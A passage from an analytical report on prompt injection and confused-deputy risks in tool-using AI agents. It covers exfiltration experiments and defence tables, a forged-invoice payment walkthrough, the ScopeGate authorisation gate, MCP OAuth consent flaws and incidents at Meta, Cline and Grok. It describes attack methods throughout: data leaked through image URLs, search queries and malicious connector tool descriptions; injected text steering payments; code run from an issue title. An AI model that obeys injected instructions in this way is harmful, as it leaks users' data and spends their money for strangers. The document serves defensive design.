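Asking for the secret in pieces made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. Averaged over the reported combinations, the agent contacted the server in about 99% of runs when asked for the whole secret and 77% when asked for pieces. The first request exposed sensitive data in 97% of the whole-secret runs and 26% of the runs using pieces. Lan and colleagues also report that the 26% figure falls to 16% when they count the first three requests, which cannot be right under their own definition because those three include the first.

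They then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
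| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The list of allowed domains gives the clearest result. The model followed the hostile instruction in all 30 runs, and the software blocked the attempt every time. The filter for suspicious addresses had an easier test than it would in practice, because one of the words it looked for, "collect", appears in the paper's example of an attacker's address.

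The last two rows are hard to interpret. Those filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they should not affect how often the model tries to send one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text when the filter was active, but they don't explain how it could have detected the filter. If the model made no attempts, the filter had nothing to block, so its perfect score is not evidence that it works.

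The experiment also favoured the attacker, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. They put the secret directly in the prompt, gave the model almost no other instructions and used only one small model. They argue that stronger models might leak more because such models follow instructions better, but they did not test any. The 88% rate is therefore a poor guide to current commercial products. The comparison between defences is more useful, because a block on a forbidden domain does not depend on which model wrote the request.

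### Fixed rules and what they leave open

A website can restrict where its images load from by sending the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists the allowed domains. The browser enforces the list however persuasive the injected text is. But data can still leak if an attacker can receive it through a listed domain, as EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both showed. Willison describes two similar failures in tools that act for a user. The default list in Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, included a public service that records incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could reach Anthropic's own servers, so an attacker could make it upload files to the attacker's account there.

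OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a check on the first domain may approve a request that ends up somewhere else. Adding domains to the approved list creates more openings of this kind, but a short list blocks pages that people need. If the software shows frequent warnings, people learn to click through them.

A restriction on outside images also protects users only in the application that enforces it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without asking for approval. Willison reported in May 2026 that these messages could contain outside images, which loaded when the user opened the message and could leak data to an attacker. That data could include links that let the attacker download the user's files without logging in.

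OpenAI's main defence checks the exact address instead of the domain. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web. An agent may automatically open only addresses in that record. An address containing Alice's salary would almost certainly not be there, because nobody had any reason to publish it. If an address is missing, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a related step, in which the user sees the information the request would transmit and can refuse to send it.

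This rule is stricter than a list of domains and more practical than accepting only the user's own addresses. It protects against data written into an address, but it would not by itself rule out the method Paul used against Claude, because an attacker's addresses could all be public and the model's choice among them could still convey information. This is an inference from the published rule, not a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT, and OpenAI also uses monitoring and other defences. Anthropic's stricter rule leaves a smaller opening of the same sort. If the model can decide whether to open a page the user supplied, the page's owner can see the decision.

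Lockdown Mode goes further by turning off many features that make requests. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for people who face unusual risks, such as executives and security teams. With the setting on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also disables agent mode and the research tool, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and restricts images in answers.

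Lockdown Mode makes the product less useful and its information older, and the protection is still incomplete. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says that injected text can still reach the model and make an answer wrong. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It also does not automatically turn off every connected app in company-managed workspaces, so administrators must decide which to allow. OpenAI advises them against enabling an action that changes something unless they are confident that no attacker can see the result. For example, a comment on a public page would reveal its contents to anyone who visited. Willison welcomes the design because its limits do not depend on a model's judgment, but he infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

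### Testing whether a system is retrieval-only in effect

A system is retrieval-only in effect if an attacker who could read everything in the model's prompt and then write its entire output still could not send any of that data to an outsider or change anything that other people or later tasks rely on. This is a better test than checking the product's list of tools, because the browser, the messaging app and the search service may all act on what the model writes.

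The first half of the test resembles non-interference, the property that Rajani and colleagues used for protecting data from unwanted changes, but here it protects secrets. Let *D* be the private data that the system can read, *u* the untrusted text and *V*(*D*, *u*) everything that outsiders can observe. For every *u*, and for any two versions of the private data *D* and *D′*, the system should satisfy

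*V*(*D*, *u*) ~ *V*(*D′*, *u*).

The tilde means the two sides have the same probability distribution, since a model's output varies from run to run. Outsiders' observations include the addresses the system requests, how many requests it makes, if any, and when it makes them.

An engineer can't try every possible text, so they would trace each route by which the model's output leaves the system. Version A passes if it displays plain text and makes no outside requests. It fails if its window loads images from arbitrary servers, or from an approved server that forwards requests. It also fails if it displays clickable links, although the data leaves only if someone clicks. If the assistant saves text to a memory that influences later answers, it fails the second half of the test even if nothing leaves the company.

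Live web search is a harder case because a search for a supplier's phone number has to send out the supplier's name, which may be private. A company could accept that but limit the query to what Alice typed, using ordinary software to copy her words into it. If the model writes the query after reading her files, the query can include their contents. In September 2025, Willison described a reported attack of this kind on Notion, a service for shared notes and documents, in which a hidden instruction in a PDF led the agent to put private data into a web search.

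Whether data leaks also depends on where people use the assistant. Version A can start leaking data if the company moves it from a plain-text window into a Slack channel with link previews turned on, even if the model, the files and the list of tools stay the same.

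## Tool calls made with someone else's authority

Version B of Alice's assistant can send mail and approve payments, so an attacker doesn't need an image or a link preview to do harm through it. One tool call with the wrong values can send money to the wrong person, even when every ordinary check on that call works correctly.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a fraudster emails the company an invoice that looks like one from its printing supplier but gives the fraudster's account number. A colleague saves it to the shared folder. Alice then tells version B to pay the printer's latest invoice, which comes to £4,200.

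1. The search tool returns the forged invoice. Alice has permission to open the file, so the assistant may read it for her.
2. The model outputs a call to the payment tool with £4,200 and the fraudster's account number.
3. The application looks for the tool's name on its list and finds it.
4. The application compares the values with the tool's schema, which defines the format they must have. The amount is a positive number, and the account number has the right number of digits.
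5. The payment system checks the credential that Alice delegated. The credential is valid and £4,200 is within her limit.
6. The payment system sends the money.

The same sequence of successful checks appears in Hardy's story of the compiler:

| Check | Tymshare | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| May this person use the program? | yes, customers may run the compiler | yes, Alice has logged in |
| Does the operation exist? | yes, the compiler can write debugging output | yes, the payment tool is on the list |
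| Is the value well formed? | yes, BILL is a valid file name | yes, the account number has the right format |
| Does the deputy have the right? | yes, the license covers SYSX | yes, Alice's credential covers the payment |
| May whoever chose the target use it in this way? | no check | no check |

Tymshare's repair, which let the compiler choose whose authority to use, would not work here. Version B already pays with the correct authority, Alice's, and the payment succeeds because she may pay anyone up to her limit. This case is closer to a companion problem Hardy mentions, in which people who run a program yield their authority to it. Trojan horses exploit this. Alice has likewise yielded her authority to her assistant, which is not malicious but can be steered by a stranger's document.

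Stricter formats don't help much either. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to extract only specific structured fields from outside material, so that free text never directly drives what an agent does. This would remove a sentence telling the assistant to forward Alice's mail. But an account number is a field the developer wants to extract, and the fraudster's number is as valid in form as the printer's. OpenAI accepts that structured outputs and isolation reduce the risk but don't fully remove it.

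### Willison's argument about tools

In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) argued that whether prompt injection matters depends on what the application can do. Little harm follows if a user makes a translation program talk like a pirate and only that user sees the result. Once the model can trigger tools, Willison wrote, injection turns "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

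Willison's main example was a prototype by the developer Justin Alvey that could search Alvey's email and send replies he dictated. Such an assistant has to read messages from strangers, so an attacker could email it instructions to forward the user's other mail to the attacker and then delete the evidence. Nothing in the basic design would stop the assistant from complying. Willison also worried about combinations of plugins. If a user installed one plugin that reads email and another that queries a customer database, a stranger's email read through the first could set off a query through the second, even though neither plugin's developer would have built that route.

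The argument holds up well, but Willison called the output harmless only when the person who supplied the text is also its only reader. That condition wasn't met for the executive director who received a false sales report from Copilot, because somebody else had written the text. Tools put the attacker in a much stronger position because the harm no longer depends on a reader believing the output. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) made a similar point three years later about assistants with access to Gmail and calendars, whose mistakes stop being embarrassing and "start being exploitable".

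### What a call can do, and whether anyone can undo it

The danger of a tool depends on the kind of action it performs. Five kinds cover most of what version B, or a more powerful version of it, might do:

| Action | Example | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | opens the salary folder | yes, until the contents reach someone who should not have them |
| Writes | changes a supplier's record | usually, if someone notices and an earlier copy exists |
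| Sends | emails a contract to a stranger | no |
| Spends | pays a fraudulent invoice | sometimes, if the bank can still recover the money |
| Runs code | executes a command on a server | depends on what the command did |

These kinds of call can be combined. A read does little damage alone but supplies the information for a send, and code can do any of the other four with whatever rights the machine has. A write can also cause harm that remains after the change is reversed. If the assistant changes the account number in the printer's record, the company can restore the old number in seconds, but every payment made in the meantime will have gone to the fraudster.

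*OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary of OpenAI's advice on building agents, similarly recommends that developers rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether its effects are reversible, how much access it has and how much money is at stake. A single rating for the whole tool is coarse, though, because the same payment tool can be used to pay a £20 stationery bill or to empty an account.

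Few of the actions agents take seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by the company's commercial customers. Of these, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

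These figures are only partly reassuring. In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. Software engineering, where people can often reverse a change, accounted for nearly half of the total. A Claude model classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see whether customers had further checks or whether some of the actions were simulated. The sample also describes agents in ordinary use, whereas an attacker will prefer actions that nobody can reverse. For instance, an injected message led the chatbot Grok to order a transfer of about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. The recipient quickly sold it, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, although about 80% of the funds later came back.

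In 2023, Willison suggested asking the user before any dangerous action. Before sending an email, for example, the assistant would show the message and wait for approval. Willison considered this partial protection, because an attacker can also try to trick the user. If the confirmation shows Alice only the printer's name and £4,200, she will approve it, since that is what she asked for. She has a chance of catching the fraud only if it shows the account number and includes a warning that the company has never paid that account before.

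People also confirm less as they get used to an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires users to approve each action by default. Newer users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Anthropic points out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may be supervising it differently. Relying on interruption makes sense for programming, but it would not protect a payment, because the money may be gone by the time Alice interrupts.

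A system also needs evidence that a confirmation came from a person. Constantin describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. The software did not check whether a click was real, so other browser extensions could forge the click that starts one of its built-in tasks and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

### Tool gating without per-call authorisation

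Alice's application itself checked that the tool existed and that the values had the right format before it passed the payment on. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examines whether widely used software for building agents does any more than that by default, and distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. Tool gating, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating, determines which tools a model may call at all, and the developer normally settles this in advance. Per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call may run, given its values and the person and session it belongs to. For example, tool gating determines whether version B has a payment tool, while per-call authorisation determines whether it may pay £4,200 to this account today.

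Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three products. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general frameworks of ready-made code for building agents. The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. For each product, Mellafe Zuvic traced the code from the model's output to the tool and looked for a fixed check that would block the call if its values failed.

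- In LangChain, the software turns the model's output into a tool name and a set of values, looks the name up in a table and runs the tool. It commonly checks the format of the values on the way. Developers can attach callbacks, which are functions that run when a call happens, but these serve for observation and cannot reliably veto the call. They can also add a step for human approval, which is not on by default.
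- LlamaIndex also checks that the name exists and then runs the tool with the model's values. If the name does not exist, the software tells the model so and carries on, without treating the event as a possible attack.
- Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions and works with keys that allow only certain operations. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and several other values as the model wrote them.

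All three products had tool gating, but none had per-call authorisation by default. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and did not examine what checks Stripe's servers may run on requests they receive. Mellafe Zuvic therefore describes the findings as design choices that leave per-call authorisation to the developer, and does not claim to have found a flaw in any of the products.

A general framework can't come with a list of each company's supplier accounts, so only the developer can write a rule that depends on one. But the framework could block a payment tool until the developer supplies a rule or explicitly states that there is none. Under the defaults Mellafe Zuvic found, a developer who forgets to do either gets a working agent and no warning. The audit covers particular versions of the code, and later versions may differ.

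### ScopeGate's order of checks

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a program to fill the gap, called ScopeGate. It sits between the model and the tools, receives each proposed call and returns either "allow" or "deny". No language model takes part in the decision. The checks run in this order:

1. **Scope.** Is the tool in the policy? If not, ScopeGate denies the call.
2. **Authorisation.** Is each restricted value on its list of permitted values? For a payment, this is where an unknown account number fails.
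3. **Money ceiling.** Is the amount a real, finite number between zero and the limit?
4. **Idempotency.** Does the call come with a key that identifies the transaction, so that a repeated request doesn't cause a second payment? The key must come from the application and not from the model.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed everything above. If an error occurs during a check, it denies the call.

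In symbols, for a call to a payment tool named *t* with values *v*ₖ, ScopeGate allows the call only if

A tool call must use a tool *t* in the set *T*, every restricted value *v*ₖ must be in its set *A*ₖ, the amount must be from 0 to *M* inclusive, and a key must be present where the policy requires one.

Here *T* is the set of tools in the policy, *A*ₖ is the list of permitted values for *k*, and *M* is the ceiling. Alice's payment would fail the second condition because the fraudster's account is not a permitted value.

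Mellafe Zuvic compared LangChain's default behaviour with ScopeGate using a mock merchant that had a tool for changing the account that receives its payouts. In place of a compromised model's output, the test used a fixed call to change that account to an attacker's. LangChain's ordinary code made the change. When the same call went through ScopeGate first, the authorisation check rejected it and the tool never ran. Because the call was fixed, the experiment shows how the software handles a bad request, not how often a model makes one. Mellafe Zuvic measured that frequency separately in a sweep of 27 models.

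In another test, Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 unauthorised calls by hand, with disguised characters in account numbers, altered tool names, values of the wrong type and strange amounts. ScopeGate blocked them all. A model called GLM-5.2 then made 40 attempts in a separate test and was told the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised calls, nine malformed ones and two harmless ones. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorised calls and allowed the two harmless ones. In simulated payment conversations, three other models each attempted a forbidden payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt.

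Ordinary software outside the model can also be wrong, as the handwritten tests showed when they exposed a mistake in an earlier version of ScopeGate. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for the result of an impossible calculation. This value is never greater or less than any number, so the earlier version, which blocked amounts greater than the limit, let it through. The current version requires the amount to be inside the permitted range, which "not a number" never is.

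Mellafe Zuvic is careful about what the results prove. The same person wrote the gate and the attacks, the adaptive attacker had only 40 tries, and the paper leaves longer campaigns and outside testing for later. The evidence on mistaken refusals is thinner still. ScopeGate wrongly blocked none of ten harmless calls, but if a test of *n* independent calls produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as

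1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For ten calls, that is about 26%. A company processing hundreds of invoices a week would want to know much more before relying on the gate.

### Why the policy has to come from outside the model

ScopeGate's protection depends on where its lists come from. Suppose version B checked each payment against a list of approved accounts that the model had compiled from recent invoices at the start of the session. The forged invoice would put the fraudster's account in both the list and the payment call, so the check would pass. Asking the model whether its own call is safe has the same weakness, because the text that influenced the call can also influence the answer.

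Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires people or ordinary software to supply every part of the policy, and forbids any change to it during a conversation. The rule also covers indirect sources and work done beforehand. A company breaks it by using one model to read invoices and fill in its supplier database, then letting version B check payments against that database, even though the two systems never communicate directly. This mistake is easy to make because reading invoices into a database is an obvious job for a language model.

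Keeping the policy separate also means that the gate works regardless of why the model produced a bad call. The cause might be an injected instruction, an ordinary mistake, or a backdoor planted in the model during training. Mellafe Zuvic notes that researchers still have no reliable way to detect such backdoors. A payment to an unapproved account fails in all three cases, provided that every call with an effect passes through the gate. If the agent has another way to reach the payment system, such as a tool that runs arbitrary code on a machine holding the credentials, the policy cannot block payments made that way.

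Even a policy that no model touches can fail if its data is wrong. In ordinary invoice fraud, a criminal writes to the accounts department claiming that a supplier has changed banks. If a clerk believes the letter and updates the supplier's record, the fraudster's account joins the approved list and ScopeGate will allow the payment. Mellafe Zuvic assumes that nobody has corrupted the list in this way, so the company still needs its older precautions, such as telephoning the supplier on a number it already had.

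### Harmful calls that the policy allows

ScopeGate's rule also permits some harmful payments even when its lists are accurate. Suppose the printer's account is on the list and the ceiling is £5,000. A dishonest printer who is owed £1,200 can send an invoice for £4,900, and if the model pays it, every check passes. A payment to the wrong supplier also passes if that supplier is on the list. The injected text has changed which permitted value the model chooses, and a list of permitted values cannot detect that. Rajani and colleagues would call this implicit designation.

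The ceiling also applies to each call separately, and the published procedure keeps no running total. An agent that makes 20 payments under a £5,000 ceiling could therefore spend up to £100,000 of the company's money. The idempotency key prevents duplicate payments if the payment system recognises and ignores repeated keys, but 20 different invoices would normally have 20 different keys.

ScopeGate has two other practical gaps. First, it checks a value against a list only if the policy restricts that value, so a value the operator forgot to restrict passes, even though a tool missing from the policy is denied by default. Second, Mellafe Zuvic defines per-call authorisation as depending on who is asking, but the published procedure uses session information only to look for the idempotency key. Two employees with different rights would therefore get the same decision unless the operator loaded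 a separate policy for each.

A better rule for Alice would tie the account and the amount to the purchase order. The account would have to be the one registered to the supplier named on the order, and the amount could be no more than the company still owes on it. Ordinary code can check both conditions against the company's records, which would stop the inflated invoice and the payment to the wrong supplier. But someone has to write such a rule for every kind of action, and many actions have no equivalent record to check against. For example, no record specifies what an email to a customer should contain. ScopeGate doesn't try to judge such text, and Mellafe Zuvic describes its role as containment rather than a cure.

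### Meta's account recovery assistant

One of the largest incidents of this kind in 2026 happened because two values were not connected, and it involved no planted document. In March, Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts that could reset passwords as well as give advice, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Strangers then asked the assistant for access to other people's accounts, and it gave them what they needed.

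Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how Instagram's account recovery tool sent password reset links to addresses not registered for the accounts. People who were locked out could ask the tool to email them a link. The system was supposed to refuse if the address they gave differed from the registered one. Because of a bug in a separate piece of code, it did not compare the addresses properly and sent the link to whatever address the person supplied. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

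According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, Meta learned of it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. Meta calls its count for Nebraska an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the password resets, and the same is presumably true of the total. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, from internal Meta documents, that about 34,000 accounts were affected and that the hackers got into 20,000 of them. Two-factor authentication may account for much of the difference. The hackers changed the user names of more than 3,500 accounts and posted political messages from some, including the dormant account of Barack Obama's White House.

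This is a confused deputy in the narrow sense. The stranger, who had no permission to change the password on somebody else's account, specified the account and the email address, and Meta's recovery system supplied the authority. Recovery is especially difficult for a deputy because it serves people who cannot log in. The comparison of addresses was therefore an important check that the requester owned the account, and without it the system had little basis for telling the owner from anyone else.

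Meta and the press disagreed about whether to blame the AI. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, describes hackers who repeatedly tricked the chatbot. Meta wrote in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended", and its spokesman Andy Stone told Isaac and Tan that internal back-end checks had failed, not the AI agent. Meta's explanation fits the evidence better, since the letter describes a failed comparison of two addresses, which no change to the model would repair. But it is a weak excuse for the system as a whole, because Tymshare's compiler also functioned as intended. Meta had given a tool that anyone could talk to the power to reset passwords, with a single faulty check as the safeguard.

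Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* offers another explanation, which is that a person used to make the missing check. A support worker might have noticed a stranger trying to redirect a celebrity's recovery email and refused, even though no written rule required it. Companies that replace such workers with agents lose this discretion without realising that their security depended on it. The idea is plausible, but the essay gives no evidence that Meta's human staff would have caught these requests, and help desk workers can be fooled too. Meta also had a reason to automate. It told Isaac and Tan that its support agents had increased the number of people recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% in a year.

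ScopeGate in its published form would not have helped Meta much, because a fixed list of permitted addresses can't express the rule that each account has its own address. Meta promised to repair the comparison before it brought the tool back. A simpler design would follow OpenAI's advice not to have a model supply values that the application already has. Meta knew the registered address of every account, so its code could have sent the link there without accepting an address from the conversation. People who had lost access to their old email would have needed another way in, with its own proof of identity.

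### An issue title and a software release

Untrusted content was central to an incident at Cline, which makes a programming assistant. Cline develops its software on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue" with a title and description. In December 2025, the company set up a Claude model to sort these reports automatically. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that the model could also run commands on the machine where it worked, so a stranger could get it to run code by putting text in an issue's title.

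Cline had restricted this system's permissions so that it could read the source code and edit issues but not change the code. However, GitHub let it share a store of temporary files with another automated process, which built new releases and held the credentials for publishing them. An attacker who could run code while the model was sorting issues could use the shared store to reach the release process. Tymshare had similarly put its billing records in the same directory as the compiler's statistics.

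The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until Khan published it on 9 February. The company then removed the system within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed available for about eight hours. This version installed another program, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who downloaded it. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and Cline found no malicious code or theft of user data, but the same access could have delivered much more harmful software.

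Cline presents the issue-sorting system as the cause of the credential theft but does not describe the moment it happened. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline of the incident, supports that explanation by listing test issues that the attacker's account opened and closed on 31 January.

Per-call authorisation would have been hard to apply here. Software can check a payment's account and amount against a list, but the input to a command-line tool is itself a program, and it is very difficult to tell everything a program will do from its text. Tool gating was the better control, because sorting problem reports does not require running commands. Cline has since adopted it, and says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no command-line access.

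## Authority passed through connectors and other agents

A larger version of Alice's assistant might connect to dozens of outside services and hand parts of a job to other agents. Each service then gets a request from the last program in the chain, and that request may include little information about who started the job or what that person allowed.

### The Model Context Protocol

Assistants often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to tools. A developer writes a connector, called an MCP server, for a calendar or a file store, and any assistant with an MCP client can use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software development kits. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 tools in public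 MCP repositories by February 2026, a growing share of which can take actions.

The current version, dated 28 July 2026, relies on OAuth, an established system that lets people give one program limited access to an account elsewhere without handing over a password. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user wants a board presentation from the company's file store. The assistant first contacts the store's connector without a credential. The connector refuses and sends it to an authorization server, where the user logs in and approves access. The server then gives the assistant an access token, a string of characters that the assistant presents with every later request. The connector accepts the token as evidence that the user agreed.

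### One approval reused for another program

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls a fault in this approval process the "confused deputy problem". The fault concerns connectors that link many assistants to one outside service, such as a calendar provider. The connector may have a single fixed identity with the provider, whichever assistant is using it.

Suppose Alice lets her assistant read her calendar through such a connector. The provider asks for her consent and leaves a cookie in her browser recording that she approved the connector. An attacker then registers a different client with the same connector and gets Alice to click a link. The provider recognises the connector, finds the cookie and skips its consent screen. The attacker's client obtains a token that lets the attacker use the calendar as Alice.

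The attack works only when four conditions hold at once: the connector has one fixed identity with the provider, it lets new clients register automatically, the provider remembers consent in a cookie, and the connector doesn't itself ask the user to approve each client. As in cross-site request forgery, the cookie acts as ambient authority. Alice approved one program, and the provider applied her approval to another because both used the connector's identity.

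The attack would work just as well if every client were an ordinary calendar program, because it does not depend on a language model misreading anything.

### The prescribed repairs

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a connector of this kind to get the user's consent for each client that registers automatically. The connector keeps a list of the clients each user has approved and checks it before contacting the provider. Its consent page must name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the tokens. Alice would therefore see a request from a program she didn't recognise. She might still approve it, but the attacker could no longer rely on an approval she had given to something else.

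The Model Context Protocol project (2026) also began retiring automatic registration in July, although connectors can still support it for older systems. Under the replacement, a client identifies itself with a web address where the authorization server can look up a description of it. Dissanayaka points out that this identifies a client without making it trustworthy, so asking for consent to each client still seems sensible.

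Each token must also be valid for only one named service. The client names the connector when it asks for a token, the authorization server writes that name into the token, and the connector rejects any token meant for another service. Without this check, a dishonest connector could use the token that Alice's assistant sent it to access another service that trusts the same authorization server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to send the name even though not every authorization server can write it into a token.

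A connector that calls another service must obtain a separate token from that service's authorization server and must not pass on the one it received. If it forwarded Alice's token, the other service might wrongly treat the token as if the connector had checked it, and that service's logs could attribute the request to the wrong program.

Dissanayaka writes that under this rule "authority never leaks sideways through the chain". This is accurate for tokens but too broad for authority in general. Suppose the connector's separate token belongs to a service account that can read every employee's files. The service it calls checks only the connector's rights, so the connector has to check Alice's. If it doesn't, it becomes a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler, even though every token is valid and used where it should be.

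The July version also removed sessions from the protocol. A connector that must keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping cart, creates a reference called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary value. Connectors must not treat having a handle as proof of identity, and the Model Context Protocol documentation advises tying each handle to the user identified by the token. A handle therefore designates a resource without granting the right to use it. Unlike a capability, it is text that an attacker might guess or get a model to reveal.

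### Valid tokens and unwanted requests

These repairs don't prevent confusion caused by text. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, describes an experiment with an assistant connected to both a trusted WhatsApp connector and a malicious one. The malicious connector's tool descriptions led the assistant to fetch the user's WhatsApp messages and expose them. Its instructions looked harmless at installation and changed after the second use. The attack didn't require a stolen token because the assistant already had permission to read the messages.

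In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale argues that identity checks establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it. Dissanayaka makes the same point about a valid OAuth grant: "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." The user consents once, but the agent may then make hundreds of calls.

Broad permissions make the confused deputy problem worse. In a guide published in May, the NSA reports that users of the GitHub connector gave it blanket access to their public and private repositories, which let malicious tools copy private content into public view. The NSA also found that many MCP products had no authentication. The guide predates the current version of MCP, but authorization is still optional in that version.

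Permissions can also build up during a long task. When a request needs more than the token allows, the connector rejects it and identifies the missing permission, and the assistant can ask for a new token. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that clients asking for a new token should include the permissions they had already requested. This preserves access that the task still needs. But an assistant that started with permission to read one folder may end up with permission to delete files, and a hostile document that it reads late in the task can exploit all the permissions it has accumulated.

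### How a summary becomes a payment

When one agent gives work to another, the permissions may travel without the limits that the user had in mind. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with an orchestrator, an agent that plans a job and gives parts of it to sub-agents:

1. A user authorises the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
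3. The text calls for a further action, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this to a finance sub-agent without the limit that the user authorised only reading.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can confirm which program called it, but it cannot tell that an outsider's message caused the request.

When Alice told version B to pay the printer, she wanted a payment, and only the account number was wrong. Here the user never asked for a payment, so a service with access to the original limit could refuse without checking the account number. The payment goes through because that limit is lost at step 4. MCP's rules would not restore it, because the finance agent can hold its own token, issued for the right service and with the user's consent to that agent.

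The same thing could happen without an attacker. Surapani and colleagues note that an orchestrator may give a sub-agent a partial description of the task, which may omit the restriction. The NSA calls the general problem "unverified task propagation", in which components pass tasks along without checking their origin, scope or intent.

Surapani and colleagues discuss, as one remedy, the macaroon, a token that can carry restrictions on how, where and when someone may use it. An orchestrator could add a time limit or a permitted recipient before handing the token to a sub-agent. This helps only if ordinary software chooses the restrictions, because the message at step 2 could influence a model's choice.

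### Forged approvals and genuine signatures

Some systems have one agent review another's work before anything happens. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when the reviewer fails. Their system had four parts:

- The Supervisor, which used no language model, passed each task along in a fixed order.
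- The Researcher retrieved and summarised information.
- The Validator approved or refused the task.
- The Executor carried out approved actions on a database of 1,000 records from the Enron email collection.

The experiment included 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, each run three times in each condition. In one attack, a routine that forged approvals replaced the Validator. In the other, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed the task already had approval.

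Both attacks ran with and without two checks at the Executor. The first check required a single-use signed token tied to the task. The second looked up the action in a separate policy, regardless of what the other agents had written.

| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | off | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval | on | 0% | 0% |
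| False claim in a document | off | 0% | 59.3% |
| False claim in a document | on | 0% | 49.1% |

The forged approvals got past the reviewer every time, as the design guaranteed, and the checks stopped every unsafe action. The false document never caused an unsafe action, even with the checks off, but it led the Validator to refuse about half of the safe tasks. The difference between 59.3% and 49.1% reflects variation in the Validator's decisions, because the checks cannot cause it to approve more tasks. The experiment is good evidence that a system can limit the harm from a compromised agent, but it doesn't show that text can pass through several agents and cause harm.

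Safin and colleagues then tested the two checks separately against an attacker who had the key for signing tokens. The token check alone gave the same results as no protection, while the policy alone gave the same results as both checks together. This is unsurprising, since someone with the key can sign anything, but it supports their conclusion that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". Signatures should still stop attackers who lack the key, though the experiment did not test this.

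The main policy used the same labels the researchers used to grade the results, so its decisions were almost bound to be graded correct. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources, and this list also stopped every unsafe action. The same group wrote the list and the tasks, and all the results come from one model, gemma4:31b.

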